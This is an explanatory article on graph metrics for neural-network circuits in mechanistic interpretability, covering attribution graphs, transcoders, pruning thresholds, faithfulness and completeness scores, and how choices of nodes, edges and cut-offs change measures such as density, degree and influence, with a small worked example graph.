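# Graph metrics for neural circuits: how they are computed, what they show and how they mislead

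## Neural networks as graphs: the background

Graph metrics for neural circuits are numbers that summarise how the parts of an artificial neural network connect to and affect one another. Most people who compute them work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal computation. They represent the network, or a piece of it, as a graph and apply network science measures developed for social networks, power grids and brains. A measure may show how densely the parts connect, which part lies on the most routes from input to output, or whether the parts fall into groups. These measures are old and mostly simple, but they are harder to interpret when the graph comes from a language model, because the researcher must first decide what counts as a part and what counts as a connection, and different choices can give different numbers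 for the same model.

### Nodes, edges and weights

A graph consists of nodes, which stand for the parts of a system, and edges, which stand for connections between pairs of nodes. An edge can be directed, running from a source node to a target node, or undirected, joining them without a direction. Edges can also be binary (present or absent) or weighted, with a number for the strength of each connection. *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* notes that two nodes with no edge between them may still connect indirectly through other nodes and edges. Such a route is called a path.

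The usual way to represent a graph is an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each node, whose entries record the edges (Sporns, 2007, *Brain connectivity*). The matrix is symmetric for an undirected graph, because the edge between X and Y appears in both nodes' rows, but it is generally asymmetric for a directed graph.

### The graph inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer's two basic components. MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers use collections of neurons to process information within one token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several attention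 heads that work in parallel.

These components all read from the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position, and add their outputs back to it (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Since adding does not erase earlier outputs, a head in layer 9 can read what an MLP wrote in layer 2. Every component therefore has a possible edge to every component downstream of it. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a software agent to search for circuits, reports 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and roughly 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model.

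The count of roughly 32,000 edges depends on a convention. The 156 components form only 12,090 pairs, but researchers usually treat each head as having three separate inputs and count the edges into each. Two of these inputs, the queries and keys, determine how strongly the head weights each position, and the third, the values, supplies the content it moves. With a single input per head, the same model has about 11,600 edges.

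Within one pass through the model, information flows only from earlier components to later ones. No path leads back to its starting point, which makes the network a directed acyclic graph. Brain regions, by contrast, often connect in both directions. A measure that relies on return paths needs rethinking before anyone applies it to a transformer.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines it more strictly as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) adds that the subgraph must connect the inputs to the logits. Both use attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, though nodes can also be finer units such as neurons.

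In one standard task, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether a circuit for this task is faithful, the researcher runs the model on the sentence but overwrites every edge outside the circuit with the value it takes on a corrupted input, one that leads the model to a very different answer. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is faithful. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, so the test often overwrites more than 95% of them.

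Removing or replacing an activation in this way is called ablation, or activation patching when the replacement comes from another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares the methods of seven earlier studies and lists zeros, averages and random noise as other replacements. The studies also differ in whether they ablate whole nodes or single edges, and whether they do so at every token or only at some. A claim that a circuit is faithful is incomplete without these details.

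Researchers usually want a score instead of a yes or no. One common form is

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted),

where each term is a measure of performance, such as the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 with the circuit alone, the score is 0.75. The complete graph scores 1, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) takes as the best possible value. *MechRL* starts instead from the divergence between the model's predictions before and after patching. Computer programs now do much of the searching for circuits, and what they return varies with the choice of graph, edge selection and faithfulness measure.

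### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are large components, and each plays many unrelated roles. Single neurons are often no easier to interpret, because most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each one over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions in the model's activations. A feature is usually active on few inputs, and people can often give it a readable label such as "Texas".

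Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both tools for finding features. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations, while a transcoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, imitates what an MLP layer does to its input and can therefore replace the layer. Because the transcoder also absorbs the layer's nonlinear step, researchers can express the direct effect of one feature on another as a single number.

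*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, builds its graphs on this property. The researchers used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and the replacement model built from it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They needed a closer match to explain a particular output, so for each prompt they added error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values. The corrected replacement matches the original's output exactly because it was built to, so the match is not evidence that the two models arrive at the output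 in the same way.

An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the linear connection between the two. A source with activation 2 and a connection of 0.3 gives an edge of 0.6. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that decides whether the feature becomes active.

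Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show how they arose, which is sometimes the important part. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The attribution graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention went there because "Aunt" came just before it. By default the graph also omits inactive features, even when the suppression of one explains the output.

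Attribution graphs often use transcoders but don't require them. *ADAG* (2026), a system that builds these graphs and describes them automatically, uses MLP neurons as the nodes between the input tokens and the output logits.

### Weight, correlation and effect graphs

The position paper *A Path Already Walked*, by anonymous authors, argues that a transformer has many possible graphs and that researchers must state which one they mean. The paper reports no experiments, but it usefully maps three kinds of connectivity from neuroscience onto transformers: structural (physical links), functional (statistical dependence) and effective (the influence of one element on another).

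| Graph | What an edge records | Term in neuroscience | Form of the matrix for brains, after Sporns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight graph | Learned weights, the same for every prompt | Structural connectivity | Sparse, directed |
| Correlation graph | Statistical association between two activations | Functional connectivity | Full, symmetric |
| Effect graph | Measured or estimated causal effect of one node on another | Effective connectivity | Full, not symmetric |

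A large weight between two features does not guarantee that one affects the other. Ameisen and colleagues computed "virtual weights", which measure how strongly one feature's output lines up with another's input, regardless of the prompt. Because millions of features share the residual stream, nearly every pair has some virtual weight, even pairs that are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Multiplying the weights by a measure of how often the features are active together removed many of the unrelated connections, but it also gave high scores to some connections with extremely small weights. The corrected graph therefore partly reflected correlations between features' activity.

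Neuroscientists know well that correlated activity in two brain regions can have several explanations. Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) describe them in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*. Either region may influence the other, directly or through other regions, or both may interact with a third. They still consider the correlation informative, because it makes some causal arrangements more likely than others. An edge in a correlation graph of a language model has the same possible explanations.

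Effects are much easier to measure in artificial networks, where researchers can observe and change every activation. Patching measures the effect of changing an activation by a given amount. Using derivatives instead takes less compute, but they describe only the response to a vanishingly small change, so *A Path Already Walked* calls them a proxy and distinguishes them from interventions. An attribution graph is an estimated effect graph, because its edges are exact for the replacement model with attention held fixed but are only hypotheses about the original model.

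The parallel with brains also fails on sparsity. A brain's structural graph is sparse because most possible physical links do not exist. In a transformer, the residual stream provides nearly every possible forward connection, so a sparse graph is usually the result of someone removing the weak edges.

### Why researchers want summary numbers

Ameisen and colleagues report that the attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning, which keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then inspects the features, labels them and groups related ones into supernodes.

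In the best-known result of this work, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and another from "capital" to "say a capital", with both leading to "say Austin". They also found a shortcut alongside these steps. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened and "say a capital" hardly changed. When they replaced "Texas" with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This case is unusually clear, and the researchers report that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

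A researcher can take one to two hours to annotate one graph in full, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). In that paper, Patel, Zhang and Hu tried to automate the grouping by giving a language model, GPT-5 mini, short descriptions of the features in a graph and asking it to sort them into supernodes. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups did as well as or slightly better than the human ones on two automated tests of interpretability. On 100 questions of the Dallas type, the procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. It cost about 3 to 61 cents per graph.

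So labelling is no longer done entirely by hand. People still read the wiring mostly by hand, because the procedure ignores each feature's layer and token position and the attributions between features. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Easier labelling also leaves more graphs for someone to sort through. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia sentences, had another model pick out ten, and found two of those interesting.

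Summary numbers may help here, since a program can compute them for every graph and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues already use several to compare kinds of transcoder and to flag prompts that their method handles poorly, though they do not treat these numbers as goals in themselves. The larger hope is that the shape of a graph also carries information about the model's behaviour. The main risk, according to *A Path Already Walked*, is that the choice of prompts, the cut-off for weak edges and the random graphs used for comparison can each change the answer.

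### A small example graph

The following graph is invented so that readers can check each measure by hand. It follows the outline of the Dallas case, and each feature stands for what would be a supernode in a real graph. All edges run from an earlier layer to a later one.

| Layer | Node | Stands for | Incoming edges and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Token "capital" | None |
| 1 | B | Token "Dallas" | None |
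| 2 | C | Feature "say a capital" | From A: 1.0 |
| 2 | D | Feature "Texas" | From B: 1.0 |
| 3 | E | Feature "say Austin" | From C: 0.4; from D: 0.6 |
| 4 | O | Output "Austin" | From C: 0.2; from D: 0.3; from E: 0.5 |

The incoming weights sum to 1 at every node that has inputs, so each weight is a share of the target node's input. For example, 60% of the input to E comes from D. Raw attribution weights need not sum to 1, and some are negative. Before calculating a node's influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of these weights (or set negative weights to zero) and divide each by the total at its target. The example starts with weights already in this form and has no error nodes.

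The graph can be written as a matrix in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues put targets in the rows and sources in the columns, so the 0.6 goes in row E, column D. *A Path Already Walked* does the reverse, which would put it in row D, column E.

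## Building the graph: nodes, edges and cut-offs

Before computing any measure, a researcher has to decide what the nodes are, what an edge records, how to treat negative effects, how to combine tokens and prompts, and which weak edges to leave out. Three options for each of these five decisions would give 243 possible graphs of one model.

*A Path Already Walked* proposes that researchers state such decisions in a "graph contract". The paper is an anonymous 2026 workshop submission with no experiments, so the contract is untested. The paper argues that without a contract, a claim that a model is modular or has hubs may mostly describe the researcher's preprocessing. The table shows the contract alongside the first test the paper suggests.

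| Decision | What the researcher states | Suggested first test |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Which components count as nodes | Attention heads |
| Edges | What an edge records, and whether it comes from an intervention or an approximation | Patching effects on held-out data |
| Sign | Whether negative effects become positive numbers or go into a separate graph | Non-negative edges |
| Direction | Whether edges keep their direction | Directed edges |
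| Prompts | Which prompts, and how their results combine | One prompt family |
| Cut-off | A threshold or target density, ideally the same for every model, and a rule for pairs with no path | Density fixed before any other measure |
| Null model | Which properties the random comparison graphs keep | Layer order, density between each pair of layers, prompt family |
| Prediction | Which behaviour the measure should predict | Recovery under patching on held-out data |

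The suggested test would count against a measure if random graphs scored just as high, or if the measure predicted behaviour no better than a simple count of components. The paper also recommends reporting how results change with the cut-off, and finding a pattern in one set of data and confirming it in another.

### Choosing the nodes

Whether the nodes are large components or features affects both the size of the graph and the mechanism it seems to show. A graph of heads and MLP layers has a fixed set of nodes, such as the 156 in GPT-2 small. A feature graph grows with the prompt because each node is one feature at one token position, so a feature active on five tokens gives five nodes. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 88 active features per token on average, so a ten-token prompt would give about 880 feature nodes before pruning. Their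 largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token.

Features are usually easier to label than heads, but they can misrepresent how a model organises information. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give the example of addition in a review by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other researchers have presented evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show "lookup table" features instead of a helix, each for a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The review attributes the difference to training, which rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry. Counting the nodes in such a graph would partly mean counting pieces of one continuous structure that the transcoder had split up.

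Node types also keep changing. The early attribution graphs had no nodes for attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers graphs that add sparse attention components and trace how queries and keys interact. These graphs can have different node counts from older ones for the same model and prompt.

### Weight graphs and rescaling

A weight graph is less objective than it looks. Its weights are the same for every prompt, but different weights can implement exactly the same function. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 3 through a weight of 2 and sends its output onwards through a weight of 4. It outputs 6 and contributes 24 to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weight to 4 and halving the outgoing weight to 2 makes the neuron output 12, but it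 still contributes 24.

The two versions of the network behave identically but have different graphs. With a cut-off of 3, the first version loses the incoming edge and keeps the outgoing one, while the second does the opposite. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this the neuron-wise rescaling symmetry. Every hidden neuron can have its own α, so a single function has infinitely many weight graphs.

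Many language models use gated neurons instead of ReLU neurons, but some of their weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. *A Path Already Walked* gives a gated neuron's activation as φ(g) × u, where g and u are weighted sums of the inputs and φ is a nonlinear function. Doubling the weights in u doubles the activation, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the change. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights therefore requires a scaling rule, such as giving every neuron incoming weights of the same total length.

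Attribution edges largely avoid the problem. Rescaling a ReLU feature by 2 doubles its activation and halves its outgoing weights, so its outgoing edges, which are the product of the two, stay the same. Its incoming edges double, but dividing each by their total removes the change.

### Correlation graphs and forced triangles

Correlations have a different problem, which is that they constrain one another. If X correlates with Y and Y correlates with Z, then X and Z may have to correlate as well. The smallest possible correlation between X and Z is

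r(XZ) ≥ r(XY) × r(YZ) − √[(1 − r(XY)²) × (1 − r(YZ)²)].

If both known pairs have correlations of 0.8, the smallest possible correlation between X and Z is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A researcher who keeps every correlation above 0.25 will therefore find an edge between X and Z under any model, and the three nodes will form a triangle.

The lowest correlation X and Z can have is 0.28. If they are related only through Y, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the triangle also survives a cut-off of 0.5. Several measures use triangles to detect tightly knit groups, but a correlation graph will contain many triangles even when the underlying connections form simple chains. A fair comparison therefore needs random correlation matrices, which are subject to the same constraint, rather than random graphs with independent edges.

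### Effect graphs and what they target

Effects come closest to what most circuit researchers want to know, but the measured effect depends on how large a change researchers make. For example, a ReLU neuron whose total input is −0.1 has a derivative of zero, so an edge based on derivatives would show no effect from its inputs. A patch that raises the total input by 1, to 0.9, switches the neuron on.

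*A Path Already Walked* works through one derivative-based edge weight in detail. For an upstream component a and a downstream component b, the researcher takes the derivative of every coordinate of b with respect to every coordinate of a, squares each one, adds up the squares and averages the total over the prompts. A component with more coordinates contributes more terms to the sum, so it tends to get heavier edges. The measure is therefore better for comparing heads of equal width than for comparing a head with a whole MLP layer.

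The researcher also has to choose which output to explain. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. It can also explain the difference between two logits. A feature that raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" by 2 each has a strong edge to both but no effect on the difference between them, so it would appear only in the graph that explains the logits separately.

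### Signs, tokens and prompts

Many graph measures accept only non-negative weights, while effects can be negative. In the attribution graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, for instance, Ameisen and colleagues found that features related to basketball raised the logit for "basketball" and lowered the one for "football". Their paper allows two ways of removing the sign. Suppose that a node has three inputs of +3, −2 and +1:

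| Input | Share with absolute values | Share with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 50% | 75% |
| −2 | 33% | 0% |
| +1 | 17% | 25% |

Taking absolute values keeps the inhibiting input but makes it count as a promoting one. Setting negatives to zero removes it. A third option, which the graph contract allows, is to build one graph for positive effects and another for negative ones. This keeps the information, but it splits any path that mixes the two between the graphs. It also leaves a path with two inhibiting steps in the negative graph, although its overall effect is positive.

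Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts, rather than after, can also change an edge's weight. If an edge has an effect of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average effect is 0 because the positive and negative effects cancel. Its average absolute effect is 1 because the effect is equally strong on every prompt.

Combining token positions makes a graph smaller. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], a text-to-image model that processes image and text in two parallel streams. The method merges positions before pruning. Most of the reduction came from the input and error nodes, because the method combines all positions of the same kind into one node per layer or per stream. Across 86 target features, the raw graphs were smaller for text targets than for image targets, but the pruned graphs were larger, with a median of 493 nodes for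 text targets and 310 for image targets.

Merging graphs from different prompts is harder, and Lindsey and colleagues list it as an open problem in their joint review. They describe attribution graphs as execution traces, meaning that a graph can show how the model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Averaging the graphs gives a low weight to a connection that is essential on a few prompts and absent from the rest. Keeping every edge that appears in any of the graphs makes the merged graph denser with each added prompt.

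### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues make all these decisions in a set order, and most later tools follow their procedure. They start from the corrected replacement model for one prompt, with attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.

To find the edges into a target node, the program runs one backward pass from that node, working back through the model to calculate how sensitive the target is to everything before it. The pass includes every route through attention heads and along the residual stream, but excludes routes through another MLP layer because other edges represent those. One edge may therefore combine many routes, some of which carry information between token positions. The program repeats the pass for each feature and output, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

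As with "Aunt Sally", fixing attention can hide the step a researcher wants to see. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on the token after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information acted through the attention pattern. A path measure applied to this graph would be valid, but it would describe the less interesting part of the computation.

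Tracing also stops at the error nodes, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. There is one for each layer and token position, and they fill sizeable gaps in the transcoders' reconstruction. For the largest transcoders, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error was worse on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

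### From edges to influence

An edge weight measures only a direct effect, but a feature may act mainly through other features. Influence adds up the effects over all paths. It is calculated from non-negative weights, normalised so that the weights into each node that has inputs sum to 1.

The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. If A is the matrix of normalised weights, with targets in rows and sources in columns, then A² holds the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The matrix of influences between all pairs of nodes is

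B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (In this formula A and B are matrices, not the two token nodes of the example graph.) The sum always ends, because a graph without loops has a longest path. When the graph has several output tokens, the procedure averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

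In the example graph, the "Texas" feature D has a direct edge of 0.3 to the output O. It also has a path through E, "say Austin", with a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Its influence is therefore 0.6. The other nodes work in the same way:

| Node | Paths to O | Influence on O |
|---|---|---|
| A, token "capital" | 1.0 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B, token "Dallas" | 1.0 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.6 |
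| C, "say a capital" | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D, "Texas" | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.6 |
| E, "say Austin" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two tokens' influences sum to 1 because all influence in this graph starts at one of them. The influences of all five nodes sum to 2.5 because a contribution counts once at each node it passes through.

### Pruning by cumulative influence

To prune the graph, the program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down for as long as their running total stays within 80% of the sum of all the scores. It then does the same with edges, using a cut-off of 98%. An edge's score is its normalised weight multiplied by its target's influence, or by the target's probability if the target is an output. In the example, the edge from D to E has a larger weight than the edge from E to O (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower score (0.3 against 0.5), because E accounts for only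 half of the output.

According to Ameisen and colleagues, pruning with these settings typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, which on its own lowers density roughly fivefold. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. They also warn that the percentages only very roughly express the influence that remains. One reason is the repeated counting in the example, since 80% of a total of 2.5 is not 80% of what determines the output.

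For one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym, the paper lists how the threshold changed the graph:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score, explained below, measures how much of the nodes' input the graph accounts for. From the loosest setting to the strictest, the number of nodes falls by almost 90%, even though the model and prompt stay the same. Any measure that depends on graph size will therefore change. Path length may change too, as may betweenness, which scores a node by how many shortest paths pass through it.

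Other researchers use different cut-offs. In one example, Hanna and colleagues keep 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. A fixed limit like this affects long prompts more, because they have more active features.

Some methods select edges or paths by their individual strength instead of ranking by total influence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every edge whose absolute attribution is below a fixed value. This simple rule can keep a strong edge into a feature that hardly affects the output, and the same value may remove more edges for one prompt than for another. The earlier *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) extends paths step by step, keeps only the N strongest at each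 length and merges them into one graph. A feature that acts through ten paths of strength 0.05 has a total influence of 0.5, yet this search could drop it and keep a feature with a single path of 0.1.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a sparser transcoder, one with fewer active features per token. Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2 for their joint review. For a given final size, they got the best graphs by starting with a transcoder that had roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted in the end, then pruning.

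### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from nodes that a researcher can interpret. The replacement score is the influence of the input tokens on the output, divided by the combined influence of the tokens and the error nodes. Influence raises this score only if it runs all the way from a token to the output through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from tokens or features rather than errors, averaged over the nodes, with more weight given to those that have more influence on the output.

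Suppose a token leads to one feature, then to a second, then to the output, and an error node supplies 20% of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 0.80 because every step is 80% explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 because errors enter at every step. A longer chain would lower the replacement score further but leave completeness at 0.80.

Real graphs show a similar pattern. Ameisen and colleagues compare cross-layer transcoders with per-layer transcoders, whose features contribute only to the output of their own layer. In one pair of example graphs, the completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78 for the per-layer graph, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Immediate inputs were about equally well explained in both, but much more of the influence in the per-layer graph began at an error node somewhere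 along the path.

After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors. The version in Lindsey and colleagues adds the output of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. So if a removed feature contributed +2 to a target and the error node contributed −2, the two cancel, and the score counts neither as missing.

Neither score measures how closely the replacement model imitates the original. The joint review reports fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A graph with every MLP neuron as a node has no reconstruction error, so before pruning it scores 1 on both measures, however hard the neurons are to interpret. The scores are useful for comparing graphs built in similar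 ways and for identifying prompts where too much of the computation is missing.

### Split features and unstable dictionaries

Even with a fixed procedure, the graph depends on how the transcoder divides the model's activity into features. Suppose a second transcoder represents D, "Texas", as two features that are always active together and each contribute half of D's effect. B has an edge of 1.0 to each half, because it is the only input to both. Each half has an edge of 0.3 to E and 0.15 to O. The graph grows from 6 nodes and 7 edges to 7 nodes and 10 edges, although the function it describes has not changed.

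Each half of D has an influence of 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3, and every other node keeps its score. "Texas" was the highest-ranked feature, at 0.6, but its two halves now share last place, behind "say Austin" at 0.5 and "say a capital" at 0.4.

Pruning makes the difference larger. If we apply the 80% rule to all nodes except the output, the original graph keeps B, D and E and loses A and C, so a reader sees only the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". After the split, the same rule keeps A, B, C and E and removes both halves of D, so the reader sees only the path from "capital", and "Dallas" is connected to nothing. A graph with hundreds of nodes would rarely change so completely, but any feature whose influence is near the cut-off could disappear in the same way.

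Grouping the halves into a supernode restores the original edges. To calculate edges between supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues add up the contributions of the sources in a group and take a weighted average over the targets. In the example, this gives an edge of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 from "Texas" to "say Austin" and an edge of 1.0 from "Dallas" to "Texas". But someone first has to recognise that the two features belong together, and the researchers found that no automatic clustering method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

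Feature splitting is common. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. When features split by context, the graph for one prompt may have no extra nodes, but graphs for similar prompts will share fewer nodes. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case that is harder to judge, in which models rhyming with "bent" seem to use separate features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. The graph looks the same whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into parts.

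Training the same kind of dictionary twice can also give different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same pattern across three models and several layers. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features (the TopK type) depended more on the seed than those using ReLU with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

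The 30% figure may overstate the consequences for graphs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while each unstable feature had little effect on its own. In a synthetic model where the researchers knew the true features, different runs could recover the same low-dimensional space but divide it into different features. If transcoders behave the same way, measures weighted by influence should vary less between runs than counts of nodes and edges, in which a weak, unstable feature counts as much as any other. But both studies examined sparse autoencoders, and neither compared whole attribution graphs.

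Standard quality scores may not reveal an arbitrary division either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. It also reports that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one of the model's features into several. A more direct check is to train a second dictionary with a different seed, rebuild the graph and report how much each measure changes.

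## Measuring size, density, degree and path length

The simplest graph measures are counts, or ratios of counts. Researchers usually read each one as a sign of how the model computes:

| Measure | Definition | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of nodes or edges | A small circuit is a simple mechanism |
| Density | Edges present divided by edges possible | A dense graph integrates information from many parts |
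| Degree | Number of edges at a node (incoming, outgoing or both) | A node with a high degree is a bottleneck |
| Path length | Number of edges on a route, by default the shortest | Long paths mean computation in several steps |
| Diameter | The longest of all the shortest paths | The most steps needed between any two connected nodes |
| Components | Groups of nodes with no edges between the groups | Separate groups work independently |

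None of these interpretations follows from a metric's definition alone. For example, a simple mechanism may use many redundant parts, and a node with many edges may have no strong ones.

### Density and the number of possible edges

The example graph has 6 nodes and 7 edges. Six nodes form 30 ordered pairs, so the general formula for directed graphs gives a density of 7/30 = 0.23. Half of those pairs run from a later node to an earlier one, which a transformer doesn't allow. Excluding those leaves 15 pairs and a density of 7/15 = 0.47. Two of the remaining pairs, A with B and C with D, are in the same layer and can't connect either. Excluding them too gives 7/13 = 0.54.

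Token positions rule out further edges in a real attribution graph, because a feature can only affect features at its own position or later ones. Suppose a feature is active at all ten positions of a prompt, and so is another feature in a later layer. They form 100 pairs of nodes, but only 55 can have an edge.

A circuit's density is its number of edges divided by the number possible. Counting the possible edges in the full model measures how much of the model the circuit uses. With one input per head, GPT-2 small has about 11,600 edges, so a circuit with 116 edges has a density of about 0.01. The possible edges can instead be counted among the circuit's own nodes, to measure how tightly its parts connect. If the 116 edges connect 30 components, which form at most 435 pairs, this density is at least 0.27.

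Density also tends to fall as a graph grows. If each of N nodes has k outgoing edges on average, the density over ordered pairs is

density = k / (N − 1).

If each node has 10 outgoing edges, a graph of 101 nodes has a density of 0.10 and one of 1,001 nodes has a density of 0.01. A long prompt may therefore seem to produce a less integrated graph even if the typical node has just as many connections. The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes, such as those in the Pythia family, and attempts to predict a model's errors from density.

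Another weakness of degree is that weak edges count as much as strong ones. A node with ten inputs of 10% each has an in-degree of 10, and so does a node with one input of 91% and nine of 1%. The effective number of inputs, which is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared input shares, is 10 for the first node and 1.2 for the second. In the example graph, the output O has three inputs but an effective number of 1/(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25) = 2.6. Removing very weak edges hardly changes this number, so it is a better guide to integration than a count of edges.

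### Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used circuit size as their main numerical measure of interpretability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

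The researchers set the density of such a model during training by choosing the fraction of nonzero weights and applying it to every matrix. They also set a minimum degree, generally leaving each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that it would not become useless. Neither number is evidence of what the model learned. The size of the circuit for a particular task is more informative, because the training settings do not fix it directly.

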